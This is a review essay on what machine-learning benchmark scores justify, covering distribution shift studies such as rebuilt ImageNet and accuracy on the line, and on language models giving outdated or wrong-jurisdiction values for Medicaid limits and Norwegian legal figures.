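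Vandenburgh proposes a condition that philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is also true in similar situations where the model gives the same answer. The Covid model performed worse when researchers combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from images of infected patients. Even its correct answers could therefore be unsafe, because a healthy patient in a slightly different position might have received the same diagnosis.

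A model can be safe even if its calculations use irrelevant features. Vandenburgh describes a model that calculates z = x + 0.3xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1, and reports that x is 1 whenever z exceeds 0.5. The irrelevant y affects z, but the answer is always correct. Finding an irrelevant feature in a model's calculations is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that its answers are unsafe.

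It is difficult to decide which situations are similar. Vandenburgh considers a detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. If SARS is rare, he counts the possibility of a SARS patient as remote, and the detector can still provide knowledge. If SARS is common in the hospital, even the detector's correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe. Suppose it flags 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient in one hospital, and 100 Covid patients and 30 SARS patients in another. Then 1% of its alarms are wrong in the first hospital and 23% in the second. On this reading, safety depends roughly on the share of alarms that are right, which a reliabilist can also measure. Buijsman's version of reliabilism, as Grote and colleagues describe it, likewise requires reliability only in a local range of circumstances.

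The disagreement is clearer when a model is accurate locally but uses the wrong features. If a model relies on the space above the shoulders, which happens to track Covid in one hospital, a reliabilist can accept its diagnoses for as long as the correlation lasts. Vandenburgh would not, because moving the patient a few centimetres could change the answer. The reliabilist's view seems reasonable if the model will stay in that hospital and someone would notice a change in how X-rays are taken. Vandenburgh's case is stronger when the model is about to move, because accuracy in the old hospital does not show whether the new one positions patients in the same way. Knowing that a model relies on the lungs gives some reason to expect it to work there.

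That knowledge is often hard to obtain. Grote and colleagues report that methods for explaining a model's decisions can be wrong and can contradict each other, and that people often know too little about causes to separate meaningful relations from spurious ones. The right features can also stop being predictive. A model that relied on the real symptoms of early Covid infections would have given correct answers for the right reasons, but many of those symptoms became less useful for diagnosis as the virus mutated. Inspecting the model would not have revealed this, because the change was in the disease. The developers would have needed new patients with confirmed diagnoses.

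## What a benchmark score supports beyond its own data

Finding new patients with confirmed diagnoses is expensive, so most claims about models rest on public tests instead. These tests, called benchmarks, combine a prediction task, a fixed dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a scoring rule, and a public ranking of submitted models. A score describes how one model did on one set of evaluation cases, but people use it to draw much broader conclusions, for example that computers are getting better at recognising images in general, or that nobody can predict how a child's life will turn out.

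### From a score to a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which a journal accepted in August 2026, compare benchmarks with intelligence tests. Psychologists have long argued about what a test score entitles anyone to conclude, and they call this field validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it to machine learning and put the central idea in one line:

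M(F) ∧ A → I.

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference somebody wants to draw. The symbol ∧ means "and". This is close to "If A, then C", except that the measurement now stands apart from the assumptions, which need a defence of their own. The more ambitious I is, the more A has to contain. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five inferences:

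| Inference | What someone concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model's expected error on this benchmark equals its measured error | The evaluation cases are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It does equally well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related tasks and distributions, and the score is informative about other scoring rules |
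| Conceptualization | It does equally well on the task in general, such as image classification | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its classes, and the scoring rule reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do better than the best one so far | The models are varied, the dataset is large, and it includes the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the model's output in a certain way | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups, and has no harmful wider effects |

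These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, an evaluation set that developers have used before can still give a fair estimate, though it may need to be larger. Nickel's test validity concerns only the early rows, where the conclusion is a numerical estimate of a model's error.

Most interesting conclusions depend on several rows, and the doubts accumulate. Someone who is 90% sure of each of three steps, with independent doubts about each, should be only 73% sure of the result. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing its conditions, collecting evidence for and against each one, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Users of their scheme must decide which other benchmarks are "relevant", and how strictly they choose can determine the outcome.

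### ImageNet, collected twice

ImageNet is a collection of photographs from the web, and its best-known benchmark tests how accurately models sort them into 1,000 classes. The lowest reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as a measure of progress in computer vision. But researchers had used the same evaluation images for years and kept the designs that scored well on them. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from adapting to those images, which would violate the first condition for generalization.

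In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether scores carry over to new data by rebuilding ImageNet's evaluation set. The 10,000 new photographs came from the same website as the originals and were uploaded at around the same time, and online workers labeled them under the original instructions. The researchers also built a new set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes. They then ran existing models, some about a decade old, on both new sets.

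| Collection | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Fall in points | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 30 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
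| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues put the drop in ImageNet accuracy at 11 to 14 percentage points, though NASNet lost slightly less. Chance cannot explain this drop, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is only about one point. So either the models had adapted to the old images, or the new images came from a different distribution despite the care taken in collecting them.

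A single model cannot separate the two, but a series of models can. If later models owed their scores to adaptation, their lead over earlier ones should have shrunk on new images. Instead it grew. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was approximately

1.11 · original accuracy − 20.2%,

so each additional point on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it came with 1.69. The oldest methods, which had the least opportunity to adapt, also lost about as much as the others or more. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to slightly harder images. When they included only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models almost regained their original accuracies. How strictly somebody filters the photographs is thus worth more than ten points, and hardly anyone would think to mention it when quoting a score.

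They also conclude that better models are more robust, but that depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of error rates. In percentage points, the best CIFAR-10 model lost much less accuracy than the worst, a random-features model. But the best model's error rate rose by a factor of 2.8, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's rose by a factor of 1.9, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

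The models' ranking held much better than their accuracies did. PNASNet and NASNet changed places, but they had started only 0.4 points apart. The claim "this model is better than that one" therefore holds under a wider range of conditions than "this model is right 83% of the time", provided that the two models are not nearly tied.

### From ImageNet to image classification

Model rankings on ImageNet also mostly hold on other datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study by Kornblith and colleagues, who tested 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks and found almost the same order. They also cite Salaudeen and Hardt, who took six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet, trained them on a different dataset, ImageNot, and found improvements of similar size. Absolute accuracy, however, often falls sharply, even after small changes to the images, so a model's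 accuracy on ImageNet is not a reliable guide to its accuracy on other benchmarks.

Whether a benchmark score supports a claim about "image classification" depends on what that phrase should cover. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 90 breeds of dog, which the organisers added to make the task harder. Each image has only one official label, though about 20% of them could reasonably have several. To compensate, the ImageNet competition allowed five guesses per image. A model could still fail after listing five sensible labels for a dog in a street if none was the official one, and it could get full marks for naming the right breed along with four unrelated labels. When experts supplied all the suitable labels for each image, the differences between models became smaller, so the official scores can exaggerate how much better the top model is even when the ranking is stable.

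Freiesleben and Zezulka reach the narrower conclusion that models which do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image-classification benchmarks. This is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a new design is an improvement, but not for a buyer who needs an error rate below 20%. PNASNet's error rate was 17.1% on the old images and 27.8% on the new ones.

### Low scores and unpredictable lives

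The Fragile Families Challenge invites a mistake in the other direction, because its scores were low. It was a competition in 2017 that used a survey of more than 4,200 American families, whom researchers had interviewed six times over 15 years. The task was to predict six outcomes for children aged 15 and their households, including school grades, material hardship and whether a parent had lost a job. The scoring rule was

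1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of predicting the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. Among 160 submissions, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. The score of 0.19 for grades means the root-mean-square error was only 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average grade for every child.

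These results would show that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if the best model were close to the best possible one and the survey contained what matters. Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt the first condition because the data had 12,942 features but only 4,242 families, even before the organisers divided the families into training and evaluation groups. On the second, they describe interviews by Lundberg and colleagues with 40 of the children and their families, which revealed recording errors, questions too coarse to capture important differences, and events that happened after the survey. One girl got better grades than expected because she had a strong social network outside her immediate family, and the survey had no information about it.

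An invented example shows how much such gaps can matter. Suppose an outcome is the sum of only two independent causes with equal variance, so anyone who knew both could predict it perfectly. If the survey covers only one cause, the best possible score is 0.5. If it also measures that cause with random error that varies as much as the cause itself, the best possible score falls to 0.25, about what the Challenge achieved for material hardship.

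Some life outcomes are easier to predict. In one study of people in their forties, predictions of hourly wages scored 0.53 on the same scale. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore limit the conclusion to the data that researchers usually have, and consider it especially well supported for young and disadvantaged people. Predictions for these people are very likely to be poor, even if they are better than guessing. A school might still have reason to use such predictions to decide who gets a tutor, because a weak prediction may be better than the present way of choosing.

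Here the scores were more stable than the ranking. When researchers drew new evaluation sets at random from the existing one, the winner for grades changed more than half the time, while all the scores stayed low. A claim about rank is therefore not always safer than a claim about scores. The ranking held on ImageNet because many of the models had widely separated scores.

### Accuracy on the line

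The straight line on ImageNet suggested that a model's source accuracy might predict its accuracy elsewhere. The theoretical bounds on target error do not guarantee this, because they allow a model that is more accurate on the source to be less accurate on the target. To see what happens in practice, Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on the first, tested them on both, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

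They plotted the accuracies on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy a is the value below which a share a of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The seven CIFAR-10 models for which Recht and colleagues print results lose between 2.9 and 12.5 percentage points on the new images, but they all lose a similar amount on the probit scale, between 0.42 and 0.47. A straight line fitted to the raw percentages also fits these models, but it would give a model with 45% on the old test only about 3% on the new one, well below the 10% that guessing achieves.

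| Trained on | Shifted test | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Second rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Worst region in 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models already trained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

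R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for. On CIFAR-10, logistic regression, nearest-neighbour methods and deep networks all lay on the same line. Changing the size of the training set or the length of training moved a model along the line but not off it. But for the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that were not, so a developer who compared models from both groups could pick the wrong one.

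Where models' accuracy in the target rises linearly with their accuracy in the source, a developer can choose the model that does best in the source for use in the target. Predicting that model's accuracy in the target also requires finding the line, by testing several models on labelled cases from the target.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found an exception in Camelyon17, a benchmark in which models look for tumours in small images of tissue. The target is a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Much of the shift comes from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. The variation remained after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model, so luck in a single run does not explain it. Randomly altering the training images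 reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy can also slope downwards when wrong labels are combined with spurious features. In one experiment, they trained networks on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour is a spurious clue to its label, until the networks made no errors on the training images. When few labels were wrong, networks that did better in the source also did better in the target, but when many were wrong, they did worse in the target. The line also sloped downwards in an experiment of more than 400 training runs on satellite images, where the region was a spurious clue and the researchers had corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5.

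The mechanism is easiest to see in a model that adds up weighted features. To fit a wrongly labelled image, the model has to rely on some irrelevant detail, so it ends up with small weights on many irrelevant features. Their effects largely cancel out in the source but may all push in the same direction in the target. Suppose the weighted sum would have to fall by 2 to reverse a correct decision. If the model has a weight of 0.05 on each of 20 irrelevant features, and the shift moves each feature by 1 in the harmful direction, the sum falls by 1 and the decision stays correct. With 100 such features, the sum falls by 5 and the decision is wrong. More training data does not necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels has more of them to memorise. In a simple artificial setting, larger noisy datasets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

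This exception also holds only under certain conditions. On the satellite images, the relation stayed positive when the labels were clean. It was weaker but still positive when the model did not fit every wrong label. Spurious features alone did not reverse it. Sanyal and colleagues deliberately added many label errors, so their experiments show that the reversal can happen but do not measure how often it does.

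A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can have similar effects. Take a task with two possible outcomes, and let the outcome flip in a random share c of cases while the inputs stay the same. A model with accuracy a in the source then has a target accuracy of

a · (1 − c) + (1 − a) · c = c + (1 − 2c) · a.

| Source accuracy | c = 10% | c = 40% | c = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 54% | 46% |
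| 80% | 74% | 56% | 44% |
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 42% |

The accuracies still lie on a line, but the line gets flatter as c approaches 50% and slopes downwards after that. If the change affects particular cases rather than random ones, the accuracies may not lie on a line. Suppose the outcome flips in one specific tenth of cases. A model that was wrong about exactly those cases in the source goes from 90% to 100%, while a model that was right about all of them but wrong about a different tenth goes from 90% to 80%.

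Changes in P(Y | X) are probably less common with photographs, since a picture usually contains enough to tell a dog from a cat. A row of data about a patient or a borrower omits much of what decides the outcome, and P(Y | X) can change whenever those omitted factors change. Miller and colleagues tested only image models, so the linear trends they found are weak evidence about tabular data.

Pooled data can also cause problems, as with the X-rays from two hospitals. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with texts, including clinical notes and hateful comments. In training, the outcome occurred in 80% of texts from one source and 20% of texts from the other. In the shifted test, they reversed these rates. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and recorded its accuracy on the group of texts where it did worst. A run's score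 on this measure under the original conditions was a poor predictor of its score after the reversal.

Five runs of one design are a much narrower test than thousands of different models. If the runs' source accuracies hardly differ, even a real linear trend would be hard to see. The result therefore doesn't refute Miller and colleagues, but it matters to a developer who has already chosen a design and has to pick one of several similar runs.

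The size of the shift better predicted the worst group's accuracy. Tan and colleagues measured the shift by the ratio between the outcome's frequencies in the two sources. The logarithm of this ratio accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation in that accuracy, depending on the dataset. We should expect some regularity of this kind, because the experiment changed only the proportions of positive and negative texts in each source. A hospital could use the relation if it knew how common the outcome would later be in each source.

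### Seven shifted tests for language models

Researchers often judge whether a language model has learned a task properly by testing it on a single dataset that differs from its training data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a good result on one such test goes with a good result on another. Their task was natural language inference, judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one of two standard datasets, and tested each model on seven other datasets at several points during training.

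A plain correlation between two tests would be misleading, because a model that improves at the task generally improves on both. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect by fitting a curve f that predicts the score on each shifted test from the score on the original kind of data. For test d at time t, the remainder is

e(d, t) = score(d, t) − f_d(original score at t).

The partial correlation of two tests is the ordinary correlation between their remainders, which are the actual scores minus the predicted ones. Suppose the curves predict 70% on one test and 60% on another, and the model gets 74% and 57%. The remainders are +4 and −3 points. If this mismatch is typical of the whole run, the partial correlation is negative.

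The correlations between scores on different tests showed no general pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and using larger models or a different training dataset did not make the results more consistent. A model could also do well on one test and fail another. After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on the MNLI dataset but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

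Part of the disorder may be noise. On three of the seven tests, the average accuracy of every OPT model was between 46% and 53%. When a model is practically guessing, a score slightly above or below what was expected is weak evidence of what it has learned. The results from the largest OLMo2 model are more convincing because it scored well above chance on the same three tests. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task, used no models much above 30 billion parameters, and could not establish whether the models had been trained on the tests. Both model families are also several years old, with OPT dating from 2022 and OLMo2 from 2024.

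A single shifted test may still help someone choose between finished models. The largest models did best on most of the tests, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether size is the reason. It is harder to justify the usual explanation of a good score, that the model has learned the right way to do the task and no longer relies on spurious clues. If that were true, the improvement should have appeared on the other tests as well.

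### When benchmarks disagree

Benchmarks for methods that combat spurious correlations also give conflicting rankings. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published results for 22 methods. The best method on the Waterbirds benchmark was the second worst on NICO++. In Waterbirds, the background is a spurious clue to whether a picture shows a water bird or a land bird. NICO++ contains objects in various surroundings, such as grass, rock or dim light.

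Their explanation is that the two benchmarks measure different things. To show this, they trained an ordinary model and one that gave more weight to rare groups, which makes the spurious clue less useful. They then compared how much probability each gave to the correct labels in the worst group:

K = log (probability under the reweighted model / probability under the ordinary model).

K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, so discouraging the model from using the spurious clue helps considerably. For NICO++ it is −0.47, which suggests that something else makes its worst group difficult. If so, a method that suppresses spurious clues would help little there.

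Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value. They tried this on eight datasets, and it gave the best or joint best result on five, but the improvements were small. On household photographs from different parts of the world, accuracy in the worst region was 59.3%, compared with 58.7% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks. On another dataset, following the advice gave 72.3%, while the method with the best average over the benchmarks they considered valid achieved 80.0%. K may explain why two benchmarks disagree, but it is not yet a reliable way to choose between them.

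Methods that predict performance without labels have a similar limit. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. One method relies on the observation that models which agree more with each other on the target data tend to be more accurate there. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.996 with the true ranking on the rebuilt ImageNet, but −0.637 on Camelyon17, where the models it ranked higher tended to be worse.

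On CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage such as fog or noise, nine of the ten methods had a rank correlation above 0.7. None did on CelebA, a collection of face images in which blond hair correlates with being a woman. Yu and colleagues think the models were confidently wrong about blond men, and several of the methods use confidence as a sign of accuracy. Nine methods also succeeded on NICO++, perhaps because changing the surroundings alters P(X) much more than P(Y | X). Like the models, these methods depend on assumptions about the shift.

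Accuracy on the line is itself a result learned from data. Its cases are pairs of datasets, which researchers chose largely because they were available. A clear line in ten pairs of image collections is good evidence that an eleventh pair of the same kind will show one too, but it does not justify choosing a tumour detector for a new hospital by its accuracy on the source data. The hospital would have to label some of its own slides and test several detectors on them to find out whether the line holds there.

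## Language models and facts that depend on date, place or definition

A hospital can test a tumour detector by labelling some of its own slides. Someone who asks a language model for the income limit of a public benefit usually has no such check, because they don't already know the answer. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. That text comes from many places and years, so an answer that was right in some of them may be wrong for the person asking.

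### One wrong answer, three matching rules

Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes in the United States, has different income limits in each state, and the limits change over time. The question "What is the income limit for parents?" therefore has no single right answer. Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, gives every such rule an index with four coordinates: a quantity q, a jurisdiction j, a time t and a definition d. If G(q, j, t, d) is the value that the rule sets at that index, an answer A to a question about (Q, J, T, D) is contextually correct when

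A = G(Q, J, T, D).

A fact's coordinates, such as its date, place and definition, are the conditions under which it is true. When a legislature changes a limit, the same question has a new right answer, which is a concept shift. Feng cites Zhang and Choi, who found that about 16.5% of the questions in a standard collection had answers that depended on when or where they were asked.

The definition matters because the same Medicaid income limit can be written in two ways. States express limits as a percentage of the federal poverty level, and the rules let applicants disregard income worth five percentage points of that level. Only some tables include the five points in the limit.

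Feng's main example is the income standard for parents in Oklahoma in July 2025, without the five points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 41%, which is wrong for Oklahoma but right at three other indices:

| Rule with the value 41% | What differs from the question |
|---|---|
| Iowa, July 2025 | State |
| Oklahoma, 2018 | Date |
| Oklahoma, 2022, with the five points included | Date and definition |

The last row implies that Oklahoma's published standard in 2022 was 36%. This answer would count both as one from the wrong state and as an outdated one.

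Feng proves that the answer alone cannot show which rule a model used. Suppose the model drew on Iowa's rule in one case and on Oklahoma's old rule in another. If the question, the answer and the list of rules are identical in both cases, any procedure that uses only these three things gives the same result in both. If that result names a single rule, it is wrong in at least one case. Someone who could inspect the training text or the model's internal calculations might do better, because the proof covers only what can be inferred from answers.

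A wrong answer can also match another state's rule by coincidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 305% as Massachusetts's limit for pregnant women, which is the current limit in both Missouri and West Virginia. The correct figure is 205%, so a one-digit error would explain the answer equally well. Coincidental matches are even more likely on yes-or-no questions, because almost every wrong "yes" matches the law somewhere.

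### How many answers belong to another state

The Oklahoma answer comes from *Right Number, Wrong State?*, in which Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the Medicaid limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 153 items in all. Each question stated the date and defined the quantity exactly. Each model answered every question twice, in separate requests, without access to documents or the web. The correct values came from an official data book. Feng compared 102 of them with an independent source, and 101 matched.

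Both models answered between 48% and 68% of the questions about pregnant women and infants correctly, but only 21% (Claude) and 28% (GPT) of those about parents. The limits for parents are harder partly because some states set them in dollars. Suppose a state's income limit for a family is 10,000 dollars a year. That is 40% of the poverty level when the level is 25,000 dollars, but about 36% when the level rises to 27,800 dollars, even though the state hasn't changed its limit. A remembered percentage therefore goes out of date every year. For parents, 12 of Claude's repeated answers and 13 of GPT's were the state's values from earlier years.

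Feng counted an answer as a substitution if the model gave it both times and it equalled another state's current value. His count depended on which other explanations he ruled out first.

| Records used to explain a wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Other states' current values only | 37 | 47 |
| Also federal reference values and the state's own values under the other convention and in three earlier editions | 16 | 32 |
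| Also the state's own values in every edition from 2018 to 2024 | 10 | 25 |
| Also every other number in the state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

Feng chose the third row as the main result before he collected the data. Someone with only a table of current limits would report the first row, which is three to five times as high as the last. The 10 and 25 are also uncertain. Feng did not check values from before 2018, so a few of the remaining substitutions may be older values from the right state. On the other hand, he counted an ambiguous answer like Oklahoma's 41% as one of the state's own past values, even if the model actually produced Iowa's figure.

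Some of the remaining cases are hard to explain away. Claude gave Kentucky's value, 218%, for one of Indiana's limits, which was not 218% in any year from 2018 to 2025. GPT answered the question about infants in New Mexico with New York's value, 405%.

The evidence for a difference between the models is weaker. A substitution counted only if the model made it twice. GPT gave the same answer twice on 93% of the items and Claude on only 77%, so fewer of Claude's substitutions could count. If substitutions made only once are included, the totals are 34 for GPT and 27 for Claude, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

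Both papers are small preprints by a single author. *GT-FENG* analyses the answers collected for *Right Number, Wrong State?*, so they amount to one experiment with two models, one area of policy and one wording of the question. The models did little or no reasoning before answering. The results are good evidence that current models sometimes give another state's value, but they do not show how often this happens when people ask in their own words and the model can search the web.

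### The same facts in three legal systems

Legal conclusions depend on jurisdiction, like the numerical answers in the Medicaid study, but they are harder to compare. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

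Yang and colleagues chose 55 legal problems that exist in China, California and Germany and wrote seven versions of the facts for each, which gives 385 sets of facts and 6,149 questions. They removed terms from the facts that would reveal the jurisdiction. In the first type of question, the model gives the outcome under one named legal system. In the second, it chooses among complete combinations of outcomes for all three jurisdictions, of which one is right. In the third, it assigns an outcome to each jurisdiction separately from a common pool.

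Models that did well on the second type often failed on the third, probably because a model can find the right combination by elimination. If only one combination has the right outcome for Germany, a model that has learned German law can pick it without knowing the law of the other two countries. It can't do this when it has to assign each outcome separately. The models were also worse at citing the right legal sources than at reaching the right conclusions, so a correct conclusion was not good evidence that the model had used the right country's law.

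The benchmark probably understates these problems. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three language models independently agreed on its answer and cited acceptable sources, and lawyers then reviewed the remaining questions. This process removes badly written questions, but also questions on which leading models confuse one country's law with another's.

### Outdated or invented

A language model's wrong answer about the present may once have been true, or it may never have been. The remedy may differ, since an outdated answer needs a newer source, while an invented one casts doubt on whether the model has learned anything about the subject. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using a list of who held each post and when. The study turned 1,342 facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners from the database Wikidata into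 3,511 questions about particular years, and tested six small models whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024.

An answer is stale recall if it names an earlier holder of a post that has changed hands since the model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends. It is confabulation if the name appears nowhere in the list of holders. Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left in December 2020, almost two years before that model's cutoff, so stale recall need not be the latest fact in the training text. A separate category contains answers such as Tom Wolf for governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was still governor at the cutoff.

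The models' apparent confidence was a poor guide to which answers were stale. Elbadry and colleagues measured the entropy of the predicted words, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation. Entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale ones and 2.93 for confabulations, but the groups overlapped so much that 31% of stale answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale answers.

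A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, did better, separating stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Another probe detected whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95, while methods based on uncertainty or correctness averaged no more than 0.57.

Part of this could come from the year in the question, because a fact can only have changed after the cutoff if the question concerns a later year. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested the second probe only on questions about later years, which lowered its AUROC by 0.07 on average. They also gave two models the same questions about posts that had changed hands between the models' cutoffs. The older model's probe almost always returned the higher score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each probe was trained on its own model's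 labels, and two probes that had learned only different cutoff years would also disagree in this way. A hospital or law firm could use the method with a commercial model only if the company gave it access to the activations.

### Dated values in Norwegian law

In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) made a similar distinction with numbers from Norwegian law, such as tax rates, student-support amounts and age limits. Each of the 916 questions asks for one value on a stated date, and a program compares the answer with the provision's history. He published his hypotheses and analysis plan before running the models. Removing flawed questions left 880. The results of two runs include the following.

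| Model | Correct | Outdated | Other wrong value | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (first run) | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (second run) | 43.9% | 11.2% | 44.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (second run) | 45.1% | 8.8% | 37.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B (second run) | 11.7% | 5.5% | 81.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (second run) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.4% | 93.1% |

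Other wrong values were much more common than outdated ones. Of Opus 5.5's 408 other wrong values, 359 appear nowhere in the provision's recorded history. Some may date from before the records begin, so 359 is an upper limit on invented numbers, but outdated values clearly account for only a small part of the errors. Haiku's row reflects refusals and badly formatted answers more than false facts.

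The outdated share is also inexact, because the preceding value is the same as the current one in 219 of the 880 items. A model that returned last year's figure for one of these items would be marked correct.

Nicolaysen's main hypothesis was that models give outdated values more often when the correct value took effect after their cutoff. Among usable answers in the second run, the outdated share was 17.8 percentage points higher for those values (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 28.9). This confirms the hypothesis under the rule he had set in advance, but he does not consider the result robust. Values that took effect after the cutoff are the newest, so they have more predecessors, on average about eight to ten compared with about six for the others. A guess is therefore more likely to match an old value by chance.

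To remove this advantage, he counted only the outdated answers that gave the most recent value different from the right one. The difference fell to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7. Across all eight models in the second run, only 56% of outdated answers gave that value, and the rest were older, like the answer about Tuchel. If a model's knowledge stopped at its cutoff, as is commonly thought, its outdated answers would usually give the value in force just before the change.

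Further training on text from the relevant country does not obviously make a model's answers less outdated. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (Nicolaysen, 2026) compares Gemma 4 with Borealis 2, a version that the National Library of Norway had trained further. Of the 411 questions that both models answered usably, 10 got an outdated value only from Borealis 2 and 11 only from Gemma 4. But the two models got just 14 and 23 of the full 503 questions right, so the comparison is between models that had learned very few of the values. Gemma 4 also made the opposite error more often, giving values that took effect after the date in the question.

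### Why the date and place go missing

A plausible explanation for both kinds of substitution is that training text often states a fact without its index. A state's web page may name the state in its header and the year in a footer, while the sentence in between says only that the limit for parents is 41%. Suppose that 80% of the undated passages about a benefit give its old limit and 20% the new one. A model that gives the old limit a probability of p then has an average loss of

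−0.8 · ln p − 0.2 · ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.8. If the model always returns its most probable answer, it returns the old limit every time. With the year next to each figure, training could lead to a separate prediction for each year instead. The old limit may be in the majority simply because people had longer to write about it.

It follows mathematically that the loss rewards matching the frequencies in the text. Missing dates and places may have caused the errors about Medicaid and Norwegian law, but this is conjecture, because none of these studies counted how often the relevant training passages omitted this information.

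Some evidence shows that the year a language model treats as current depends on its training text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) prompted models with "In 1960 there", varying the year. A model continues with "was" or "were" for past years and "is", "are" or "will" for the present and future. The first year for which the present and future verbs are more probable than the past ones is the model's implied current year. For 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, this was on average within 0.85 years of the date when their training data ended.

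The researchers then counted years and verb tenses in the training text of two OLMo2 models, each trained in two stages on different collections of text. Exact matches of the phrase implied a current year of 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The year implied by the models' output rose from 2021 to 2023 for one model and from 2022 to 2024 for the other. Because the counts and the models both shifted, a link to the training text is credible, but choosing a verb tense is much simpler than recalling a state's income limit.

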